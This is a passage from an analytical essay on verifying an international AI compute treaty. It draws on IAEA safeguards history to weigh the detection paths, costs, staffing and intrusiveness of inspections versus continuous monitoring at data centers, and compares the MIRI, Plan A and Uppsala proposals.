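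The inspectorate also has to ask what one more person could accomplish. A large hidden stock is no reason to send out inspectors who have nowhere to go. Suppose a routine visit to a declared site has a 1% chance of finding 1,000 missing chips, for an average of 10 chips per visit. A visit to a suspected site of 5,000 chips, if it takes the same effort, does better when:

chance that the tip is right > 10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2%

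A report from an employee would easily pass this test, while a building picked from satellite images for its large rooftop fans might not. When there are few good tips, the next hire should probably be an analyst who compares factory output, customs records and declared inventories, since a discrepancy can show that chips are missing before anyone knows where they went.

The calculation undervalues routine visits, which find little partly because they deter hosts from removing chips. If the inspectorate assigned all its inspectors to follow up tips, the 1% would soon rise. It should therefore first fund enough random visits to make removing chips from declared sites not worth the risk, and only then weigh further routine visits against following up tips.

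## Adjusting inspection effort from state to state

An inspectorate that checks several hosts also has to decide how much effort each one needs. The simplest policy is to inspect identical facilities the same way, wherever they are. The IAEA did this for years before it began to tailor its inspections to each state, which led to a bitter argument with some of its members.

### From facilities to states

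From the late 1980s, the IAEA followed its *Safeguards Criteria*, which set how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility and material. The criteria were based on the same pessimistic assumptions about every state's abilities. Two identical reactors therefore got the same inspections, even if one country had a large nuclear industry and the other had no other nuclear facilities. The IAEA acknowledged in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) that under this approach it had paid little attention to the state as a whole, a weakness that Iraq had exposed.

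In states that accept the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To draw it, the agency must find no sign of diverted material, undeclared material or undeclared activities. It reviews the conclusion every year. In states without the protocol, it concludes only that the declared material remains in peaceful use.

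Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can apply *integrated safeguards*, which combine ordinary inspections with the protocol's extra measures to avoid unnecessary work. For example, if inspectors have good evidence that a state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, they can safely take longer to notice missing fuel.

The *state-level concept*, a term the IAEA has used since 2004, extends this thinking to every state with a safeguards agreement. The agency's staff start with an *acquisition path analysis*, a list of every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb, whether or not they think the state wants one. For each step on a path, they set a *technical objective*, the activity inspectors must be able to detect. They rank the objectives and choose ways to meet them. An *annual implementation plan* then schedules the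 year's inspections and work at headquarters.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another secret site. This path has four technical objectives, two at declared facilities and two elsewhere. The annual plan has to address every objective on every plausible path unless the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for the state, in which case it can select some objectives each year.

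In 2014, the 53 states under integrated safeguards had 75% of the nuclear material that the IAEA safeguarded and used about half of its safeguards budget. The 55 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol had 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. Per unit of material, the second group cost at least 15 times as much to safeguard. Trust explains only part of the difference, because even a small stock needs visits. The group also included Iran, where inspectors spent more than 1,000 person-days a year, according to Rauf.

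### What changed in Japan

The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Japan in June 2004. That September, Japan became the first country with an extensive nuclear industry to move to integrated safeguards. The deadline for detecting missing spent fuel went from three months to a year.

The IAEA was more cautious about a plant that made plutonium fuel for two experimental reactors. Nagatani, Asano and colleagues describe the old routine in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. Inspectors came every month, spending 14 person-days on each of 11 visits (154 a year) and about 25 more on the annual inventory. The operator spent more than twice as many person-days helping them.

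An IAEA advisory group recommended keeping the one-month detection deadline for this kind of plutonium and meeting it in other ways, through remote monitoring and unpredictable inspections. The operator's proposal compares with the old routine as follows:

| | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Visits between inventories | 11 a year, on known dates | Random dates, with 30 minutes' notice |
| Inspectors' person-days | About 179 a year | Fewer, but with no estimate of the saving |
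| Days when the plant stops for inspectors | 25 a year | 3 a year, for the inventory |
| Operator's material accounts | Monthly | About weekly |
| Movements of material | Unattended instruments, some already sending data off site | Remote monitoring of the whole plant |

On the day of a random inspection, the operator would get notice at 8:30 and give the inspectors a list of all the material within 20 minutes. The inspectors would choose a sample and start by 9:00, when material normally began to move. If a chosen item was being processed, they would set up portable cameras around it and measure it afterward. Inspectors at a data center could likewise keep a camera pointed at a busy server until its job finished.

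Random inspections requiring fewer person-days began in August 2008 at a plutonium conversion plant on the same site, according to *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* (Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues, 2016).

### The argument over fairness

The state-level concept became the subject of "heated disagreement" in 2012, according to VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021). Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, called the response to the 2013 report "decidedly vitriolic". Russia and other critics objected that the concept was subjective, treated states unequally and let foreign intelligence influence inspections.

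To the charge of subjectivity, the IAEA replied that it would consider only six factors:

- the state's type of agreement and the latest safeguards conclusion
- its nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether measures such as remote monitoring are practical there
- its cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience in the state

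The agency said it would assess these factors from facts, such as whether reports arrived on time and whether inspectors got their visas, and would not grade states or consider politics. This is convincing for the first two factors but less so for cooperation, because even though late reports can be counted, someone has to judge how many justify another inspection.

The IAEA promised to use the same procedures in all states with the same type of agreement, though it did not promise the same number of visits. The agreements themselves are unequal, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, Russia and China, have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from a list they offer.

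The IAEA accepts information that states collect about one another "through national means", which can include intelligence. It said it reviews this information rigorously and asks the state concerned for clarification when necessary. It also said that most of its information comes from the inspected states and its own work, including about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts each year. That figure doesn't really answer the objection, because one intelligence report about a secret plant could affect inspections more than all of those entries.

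The agency held six technical meetings with its members in 2014 and promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. It also kept the old criteria as the main basis for inspecting declared facilities in states without the broader conclusion, so the change had the least effect on the states under the most suspicion. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up mostly of European states, supported the concept. According to NTI, an American nonprofit, the IAEA finished updating its 53 existing state plans in 2016. But VCDNP found that members were still debating the concept in 2021.

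In its own 2014 evaluation, the IAEA said random inspections had improved coverage and strengthened deterrence at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. It also reported that evaluating all the information about a state had in several cases exposed material and activities that the state should have declared.

### Four paths to a forbidden training run

A compute inspectorate could also start by listing the paths a host could take to violate the treaty. The host could misuse chips at a declared site, move them to a hidden one, build up an undeclared stock, or rent chips abroad.

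Two hypothetical states are parties to a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The large state has 500,000 chips at five sites, each like the example site, and makes 40,000 more a month. The small state has 4,000 chips at one site and imports all its chips. At the chip speed used in earlier examples, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days.

A host that moves chips also needs time to remove and reinstall them. If ten crews each took half an hour to remove a server and another half hour to reinstall it, the large state would finish training soonest by moving about 7,500 chips. The move would take four days and the training another four. Training would take longer with fewer chips, and moving more chips would take longer.

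If a host builds up a hidden stock and each chip joins the run on arrival, the time is roughly:

days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ √(2 × 29,000 ÷ chips arriving per day)

The table assumes that any hidden hall already has power and cooling.

| Path | Large state | Small state | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse at a declared site | 7 hours at one site | 7 days | Network taps and their records |
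| Moving chips to a hidden site | 8 days with 7,500 chips | Just over 2 weeks with 2,000 chips | Doors and chip counts |
| Building up a hidden stock | 66 days if 1% of factory output goes unrecorded | About 130 days if it smuggles in 100 chips a month | Factories and exporters |
| Renting 10,000 chips abroad | 3 days | 3 days | The company that owns the chips |

The large state's sites need continuous monitoring, and someone needs to check the records within hours. The inspectorate should also compare the factories' output with the declared inventory every month. By the first monthly check, the unrecorded chips could have completed only about a fifth of a forbidden run.

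At the small state's site, checking the tap records every six days would leave a day to act, and inspectors could test the instruments on occasional random visits. But the state's fastest path is to rent chips abroad, and more visits to its own data center would not detect that. If the host country has joined the treaty, the taps there should record the run. If it hasn't, the inspectorate will have to rely on payment records, interviews and intelligence.

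Small states still need some monitoring. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that scattered data centers lose little efficiency. If so, 25 small states with 4,000 chips each could together match the example site.

An annual plan would go out of date quickly. If the small state bought another 12,000 chips, the time it needed at its own site would fall from seven days to less than two. Better algorithms would shorten that time too. The inspectorate should therefore repeat the analysis after every large delivery of chips and every major advance in algorithms.

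### Would rivals accept unequal inspections?

Japan's lighter inspections depended on a long record and on the Additional Protocol's wide access. A new compute treaty would have no such record. A broader conclusion about chips would also require evidence that the host had no hidden stock, which would be very hard to provide at first, since the high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low one.

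The path analysis could still work from the first day, because it depends on what a state could do, not on how much others trust it. A good record could later justify fewer routine visits, but it shouldn't extend the detection deadline at the most dangerous sites, because a site that can reach the limit in seven hours could still do so after ten years of compliance. Japan's good record likewise didn't extend the deadline for its plutonium.

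In a treaty between only the United States and China, the objection about subjectivity would be stronger than it was at the IAEA. Each side's inspectors would judge a rival's cooperation, and either government could give the other a bad rating to gain leverage in a trade dispute. Neither country has been inspected under the full state-level approach, because their voluntary agreements cover only selected facilities. Both countries would probably want a rule that leaves no room for such judgments.

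The simplest such rule is an equal number of visits, like the 18 a year that each side had under New START. Suppose one country has 60 large data centers and the other has 40. If each country received 18 visits a year, inspectors would visit each site in the first country about every 40 months and each site in the second about every 27 months. The country with more sites would face less scrutiny at each one, and could reduce it further by building more.

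Applying the same rule to every site would be better. For example, any site that could reach the limit within a day would need continuous monitoring, and every slower site would have the same daily chance of a random visit. The country with 60 sites would then host more inspectors, but both governments could calculate the difference from the declared chip counts. If that country insisted on equal totals, the treaty could give both countries the same quota of visits and apply the common rule only to instruments.

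Each side could also use part of its quota to follow up on its own intelligence. New START inspectors chose which sites to visit, and the same right in a compute treaty would let a government act on a secret tip about a declared site without revealing the source.

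## Comparing costs and intrusiveness and combining the two approaches

Whichever rule two governments use to allocate inspections, they have to pay for the monitoring and accept what a rival learns from it. Cost is the smaller obstacle, at least for large data centers.

### What each method costs

Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He thinks paying far more to prevent a catastrophe would be sensible, but expects governments and companies to accept a cheap system more readily.

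If the example site cost $4 billion to build, including $3 billion for 100,000 chips, Cankaya's upper limit would be $400 million and his ideal would be $40 million, measured against the whole cost. The table uses an assumed cost of $1,500 per inspector-day, which is about three times an inspector's daily pay because it also covers travel and preparation.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps at the boundary | Under $400,000, once | Under 0.01% of the data center's cost |
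| Network taps inside the building | $8 million to $60 million, once | 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's cost |
| Drives for two years of traffic, with a second copy | About $100 million, once | Four times €22.5 million |
| Four guard posts, staffed day and night | $6.6 million a year | 4,380 inspector-days |
| Twelve three-day visits by teams of ten | $540,000 a year | 360 inspector-days |
| Switching off the whole site | $4.8 million a day | $2 per chip-hour |

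The percentages for the taps come from Cankaya. The taps and drives together would cost about 3% to 4% as much as the data center, not counting cameras, auditing computers and installation. That is within the upper limit but well above the ideal. Most of the cost is for storage, which is estimated by assuming that every token travels in its own wrapper. If the host sent ten tokens in each wrapper, the drives would cost little more than a tenth as much, and the total could fall below 1%.

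Cost estimates for the AI Futures Project's Plan A are lower. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, say the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. New buildings should be cheaper to monitor than old ones, because their designers can leave room for the taps.

Visits are much cheaper at the example site, where twelve a year would add about 0.01% of the construction cost annually. But a team costs about the same at any site, so the same visits would add more than 1% a year at a 1,000-chip site, which might cost $40 million. Smaller teams or fewer sites could reduce this expense. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body require a host to consolidate its chips, and suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of an international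 airport.

The host's largest expense could be idle chips. Taking 300 servers out of service for two hours each would cost less than $10,000, but wiping every rack's memory once a week would cost about $250 million a year if each wipe took 24 hours, as Amodo's first tests suggest. A treaty that requires frequent wipes therefore depends on engineers making them much faster.

### Finding enough inspectors

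Finding enough inspectors may be harder than finding the money. If a treaty covered 500 sites and inspectors visited each one 12 times a year, they would make 6,000 visits. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. With teams of ten staying three days, the 6,000 visits would take 180,000 inspector-days a year. That would require about 820 inspectors, each spending 220 days a year at data centers, while the OPCW has about 100 inspectors.

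The pay gap is a reason to use AI engineers sparingly. Suppose each team of ten included two senior engineers earning $1.75 million a year each, the middle of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. Together they would earn more than four times as much as the other eight inspectors combined. Calling in engineers only when needed would avoid most of that expense. The inspectorate should also let good staff stay, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on inspectors for a loss of expertise.

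Continuous monitoring requires fewer people to travel than periodic inspection does, but more people to maintain instruments and review their data. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. The example site alone might need 5,000 seals. Software can do most of the data review, but someone must always be on duty in case an alarm needs a human decision. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, so five desks covering all 500 sites would take about 25. Even with several hundred technicians to maintain the equipment, the inspectorate might employ fewer people than it would need to visit every site monthly.

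### What a rival could learn

States need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a crisis or a war. The arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare, according to Daley's 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Put simply, an agreement is possible only if:

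access needed for assurance ≤ access the host can safely allow

The condition is hardest to meet when states can't check compliance from a distance and inspectors must enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing system of inspections, though disputes over export controls and other matters also helped prevent one.

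Data centers fall somewhere in between. They are large and need a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival would also learn from the answers how quickly the country could assemble computing power in an emergency and which sites support its military.

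Continuous monitoring mainly reveals when a site is busy, while inspections reveal its equipment. The host can examine everything an instrument sends out, but it can't find out what an inspector noticed. It can cover equipment before an inspection, though, and Cankaya suggests that the host could also insist on teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. Daley accepts that satellites, sensors and automated analysis let states verify more while intruding less, but argues that the same analysis extracts more secrets from the data. A series of reports confirming compliance could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's data centers are, and a rival could combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.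 Better analysis therefore reduces both the access needed for assurance and the access that is safe to allow, and agreement becomes easier only if the access needed falls faster.

Daley addresses this with a requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Three features of the designs already described help meet this requirement.

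Limiting what a monitor reports reduces how much information leaves the site. A power meter that reports a number from 0 to 1,000 every minute sends about 5 million bits a year. If it reported only once a day whether the site had stayed within an agreed limit, it would send 365 bits a year. But the example site can finish a forbidden run in seven hours, so a daily report could arrive after the run had ended. Faster detection requires more frequent reports, which reveal more to a rival about when the site is busy.

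Storing the data with the host, as in Cankaya's system, addresses Daley's concern about future analysis, because a rival never receives the data. The rival could still estimate how busy the site is by counting the traffic fingerprints that arrive each hour, unless the host padded the traffic with dummy messages.

Joint review, in which computers from both sides must agree before releasing a result, lets the host check what the inspectorate learns from an audit. It can't show what the inspectorate does with the result, so the host should assume that a rival will keep everything it receives and study it with better software in ten years. Daley considers it unproven that any such system would protect secrets from a determined state.

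### Continuous verification in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues rely most heavily on continuous monitoring. Under their draft treaty, the host accepts continuous verification of how it uses the chips at every declared site. The methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and re-running declared work. If these methods don't provide enough assurance, the host must switch the chips off and let inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off.

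The draft treaty relies on less frequent checks for chip movements and inventories. Each host would send an updated register of its chips at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead so that inspectors could watch it. Inspectors would also oversee the first 120 days, when hosts would gather their chips into declared sites. The draft also provides for challenge inspections.

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. These examples show that companies can work under constant supervision, but the supervisors are officials of their own government, and a Chinese inspector in an American data center would raise very different fears.

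The rule for switching off chips is probably the draft's best protection against immature technology, but it may be hard to enforce. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to switch off one of its own sites. Giving sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors would suit military data centers, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this as unfair.

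For some rules, Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, would demand evidence that identifies every piece of work. He argues that a site's total training FLOP, or its split between training and inference, is weak evidence of whether the host runs only approved models. Identifying every piece of work would make it possible to verify many more rules, but the host would also have to keep far more sensitive records.

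### Licensed data centers in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's plan would let AI development continue under limits that the United States and China raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers called "whitesites", where instruments would show both governments what the chips were doing. The project expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare.

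Auditors would visit the licensed sites to make sure nobody had compromised the instruments, and other auditors would check the chip factories. The visits would therefore mainly protect the continuous monitoring. A second post, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, adds that companies training AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of each run. The chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them.

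Supporters call this arrangement "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet. Friedman is right that some trust is still needed, but good engineering can reduce it. For example, neither side has to trust the other's auditing computers if its own computers must confirm the result.

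In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project identifies a more serious gap. The project's plan describes how each country could disable the other's chips, but has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point except bargaining between leaders. The project replied that its proposal still improves on the present situation and that it would welcome a better procedure. This doesn't answer the objection, because a government would want to know what happens after a failed audit before it gave a rival the power to disable its chips, which could cripple its economy.

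The critic also fears surveillance, because taps that can read the traffic would give governments access to nearly everything people do with AI. Taps that send only fingerprints would stop a foreign inspectorate from reading conversations, but the host would have to store the conversations, and its own government could search them. Plan A would exempt some consumer services from keeping records. According to the critic, the guaranteed exemption would cover up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and the project replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share. But auditors couldn't check the exempt services' traffic without records. Even the smaller exemption would cover as much computing power as the example site, which can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so those chips would need another safeguard, such as cables too slow for training.

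Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, as the post says, that decline would offset a 3% increase in about a month. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but pharmacies don't have to admit inspectors from a rival state.

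Hidden chips remain a problem for the plan as well. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and reports that team members' intuitions differ.

### The Uppsala proposal and its treaty data

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, used a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases, and inspectors from an international institution carried out 4.9% of the mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an international institution carried out 47.4%.

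From this they conclude that a treaty with many parties needs its own inspectorate. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred could hardly all do so, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that prohibit concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two states, but a wider compute treaty could easily copy them.

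The proposal's first layer is a global network that would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteer. It is modeled on the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. In the second layer, inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a state. The third layer is the automatic trigger for challenge inspections.

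This design is the least intrusive of the three, but it would probably detect the fewest violations at declared sites. Seismographs in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a forbidden training run can look like ordinary work to an electricity company, and a cheating host won't volunteer readings that would expose it. The network could be more useful for finding undeclared sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect the rules to need continuous revision, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months.

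### One site under four regimes

The table compares four ways of monitoring the example site. It assumes that a forbidden run lasts 29 days, that inspectors always recognize the run if they arrive during it, and that the instruments have a 90% chance of detecting it. Nobody has measured the instruments' detection rate against a host that disguises its work.

| Regime | Coverage of a 29-day run | Detection speed | Cost | Intrusiveness |
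|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four announced visits a year | Close to 0% if the host trains between visits | Up to three months, and only for lasting traces | $180,000 a year | Low, because the host has time to cover secrets |
| 12 random visits a year | 62% | About 13 days into the run, on average, if a visit catches it | $540,000 a year | Moderate, because the host has little time to prepare |
| Instruments alone | 90% | Hours, if someone reviews the data | About $110 million to $160 million once, plus upkeep and data review | High for the timing of work, low for its content |
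| Instruments and 12 random visits | 96% if the two fail independently | Hours for most runs | As above, plus $540,000 a year | Highest, because a rival gets both kinds of information |

The combined figure comes from the chance that both methods miss the run:

0.10 × 0.38 ≈ 0.04

Adding visits to the instruments would cut the share of missed runs from one in ten to about one in 26, for an annual cost of no more than 0.5% of the equipment bill. That is a bargain if the failures really are independent. More generally:

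combined chance = 90% + 10% × (chance that visits catch a run the instruments missed)

A host could make training look like ordinary customer work well enough to fool both the instruments and the inspectors. If such disguises caused half of the instruments' failures, visits would catch only about 31% of the runs that the instruments missed, and the combined chance of detection would fall to 93%. If they caused all of the failures, the combined chance would be 90%, the same as with instruments alone.

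Even the 90% could be too high, because a weakness shared by both methods limits the combined chance, as with identical seals. If there is a 20% chance that the host has found a disguise that defeats both methods, and the original percentages apply only if it hasn't, the combined chance is 0.8 × 96%, or about 77%.

Visits can also detect more than an assumption of independence suggests, if inspectors look for anything that could stop the instruments from working properly. Suppose the host has bypassed a tap with a hidden cable and leaves it in place for a year. If each of ten random visits that year has a 30% chance of finding the cable, inspectors have a 97% chance of finding it. They might find it months after the run, but the host would have to weigh that risk before starting. Inspectors should therefore spend more time testing taps and tracing cables than repeating counts that the cameras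 already support.

For a seven-hour run, the timing of visits hardly matters. A random visit has a 3% chance of falling on the right day, so visits would raise the chance of catching the run in progress only from 90% to 90.3%. At a site this fast, visits are useful mainly for checking that the instruments still work properly. Instruments alone would still be a poor choice, because without visits nobody would know whether they still had a 90% chance of catching a run.

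### An order of deployment

The equipment won't all be ready at once, so the mix of monitoring and inspection has to change as it arrives. The times in the table run from the start of the treaty and assume no preparation beforehand.

| Time | Continuous monitoring | Inspectors' work |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Cameras, power meters and guards at the doors | Living at the largest sites and counting the chips |
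| First year | Taps at the boundary, reporting seals and a room for joint audits | Random visits to smaller sites, with residents still at the largest |
| One to two years | Taps inside the buildings | Random visits everywhere, with residents leaving sites where the instruments pass their tests |
| Two years or later | Security features in the chips | Fewer visits, mostly to test equipment and follow up anomalies |

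At first, the chips themselves would need restrictions, because cameras and power meters can't show what a busy site is computing. The host could switch off any chips it didn't need and connect the rest with slow cables. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the AI methods of 2025, slow connections prevent large-scale training but still allow chips to run finished models.

The largest sites should come first. Scher and colleagues describe one possible timetable, in which hosts would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days. A host would then have longer to hide the chips at its smaller sites, but the inspectorate could reduce that risk by collecting sales records for every site on the first day.

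Taps inside the buildings will take longer, and security features in the chips will take longer still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state trying not to get caught. Hosts would then have to replace their chips, which might take four more years, or modify existing ones, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two.

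Governments can start the engineering without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends shared sites for testing hardware, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center built as a demonstration. Harack and colleagues expect early research to reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. A demonstration site would also let American and Chinese engineers attack the equipment without access to either country's secrets.

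Resident inspectors should leave a site only after the instruments have passed a test there, rather than on a fixed date. The two sides could plant 200 simulated violations while the residents were still present and have the instruments and the inspectors look for them separately. Suppose the instruments caught 180 and the inspectors caught 120, including 6 of the 20 that the instruments missed. The combined rate would be 93%, below the 96% expected if the two methods' misses were independent. Engineers could then examine the 14 violations that both missed. If most of them relied on the same trick, the residents should stay until there was a way to detect it.
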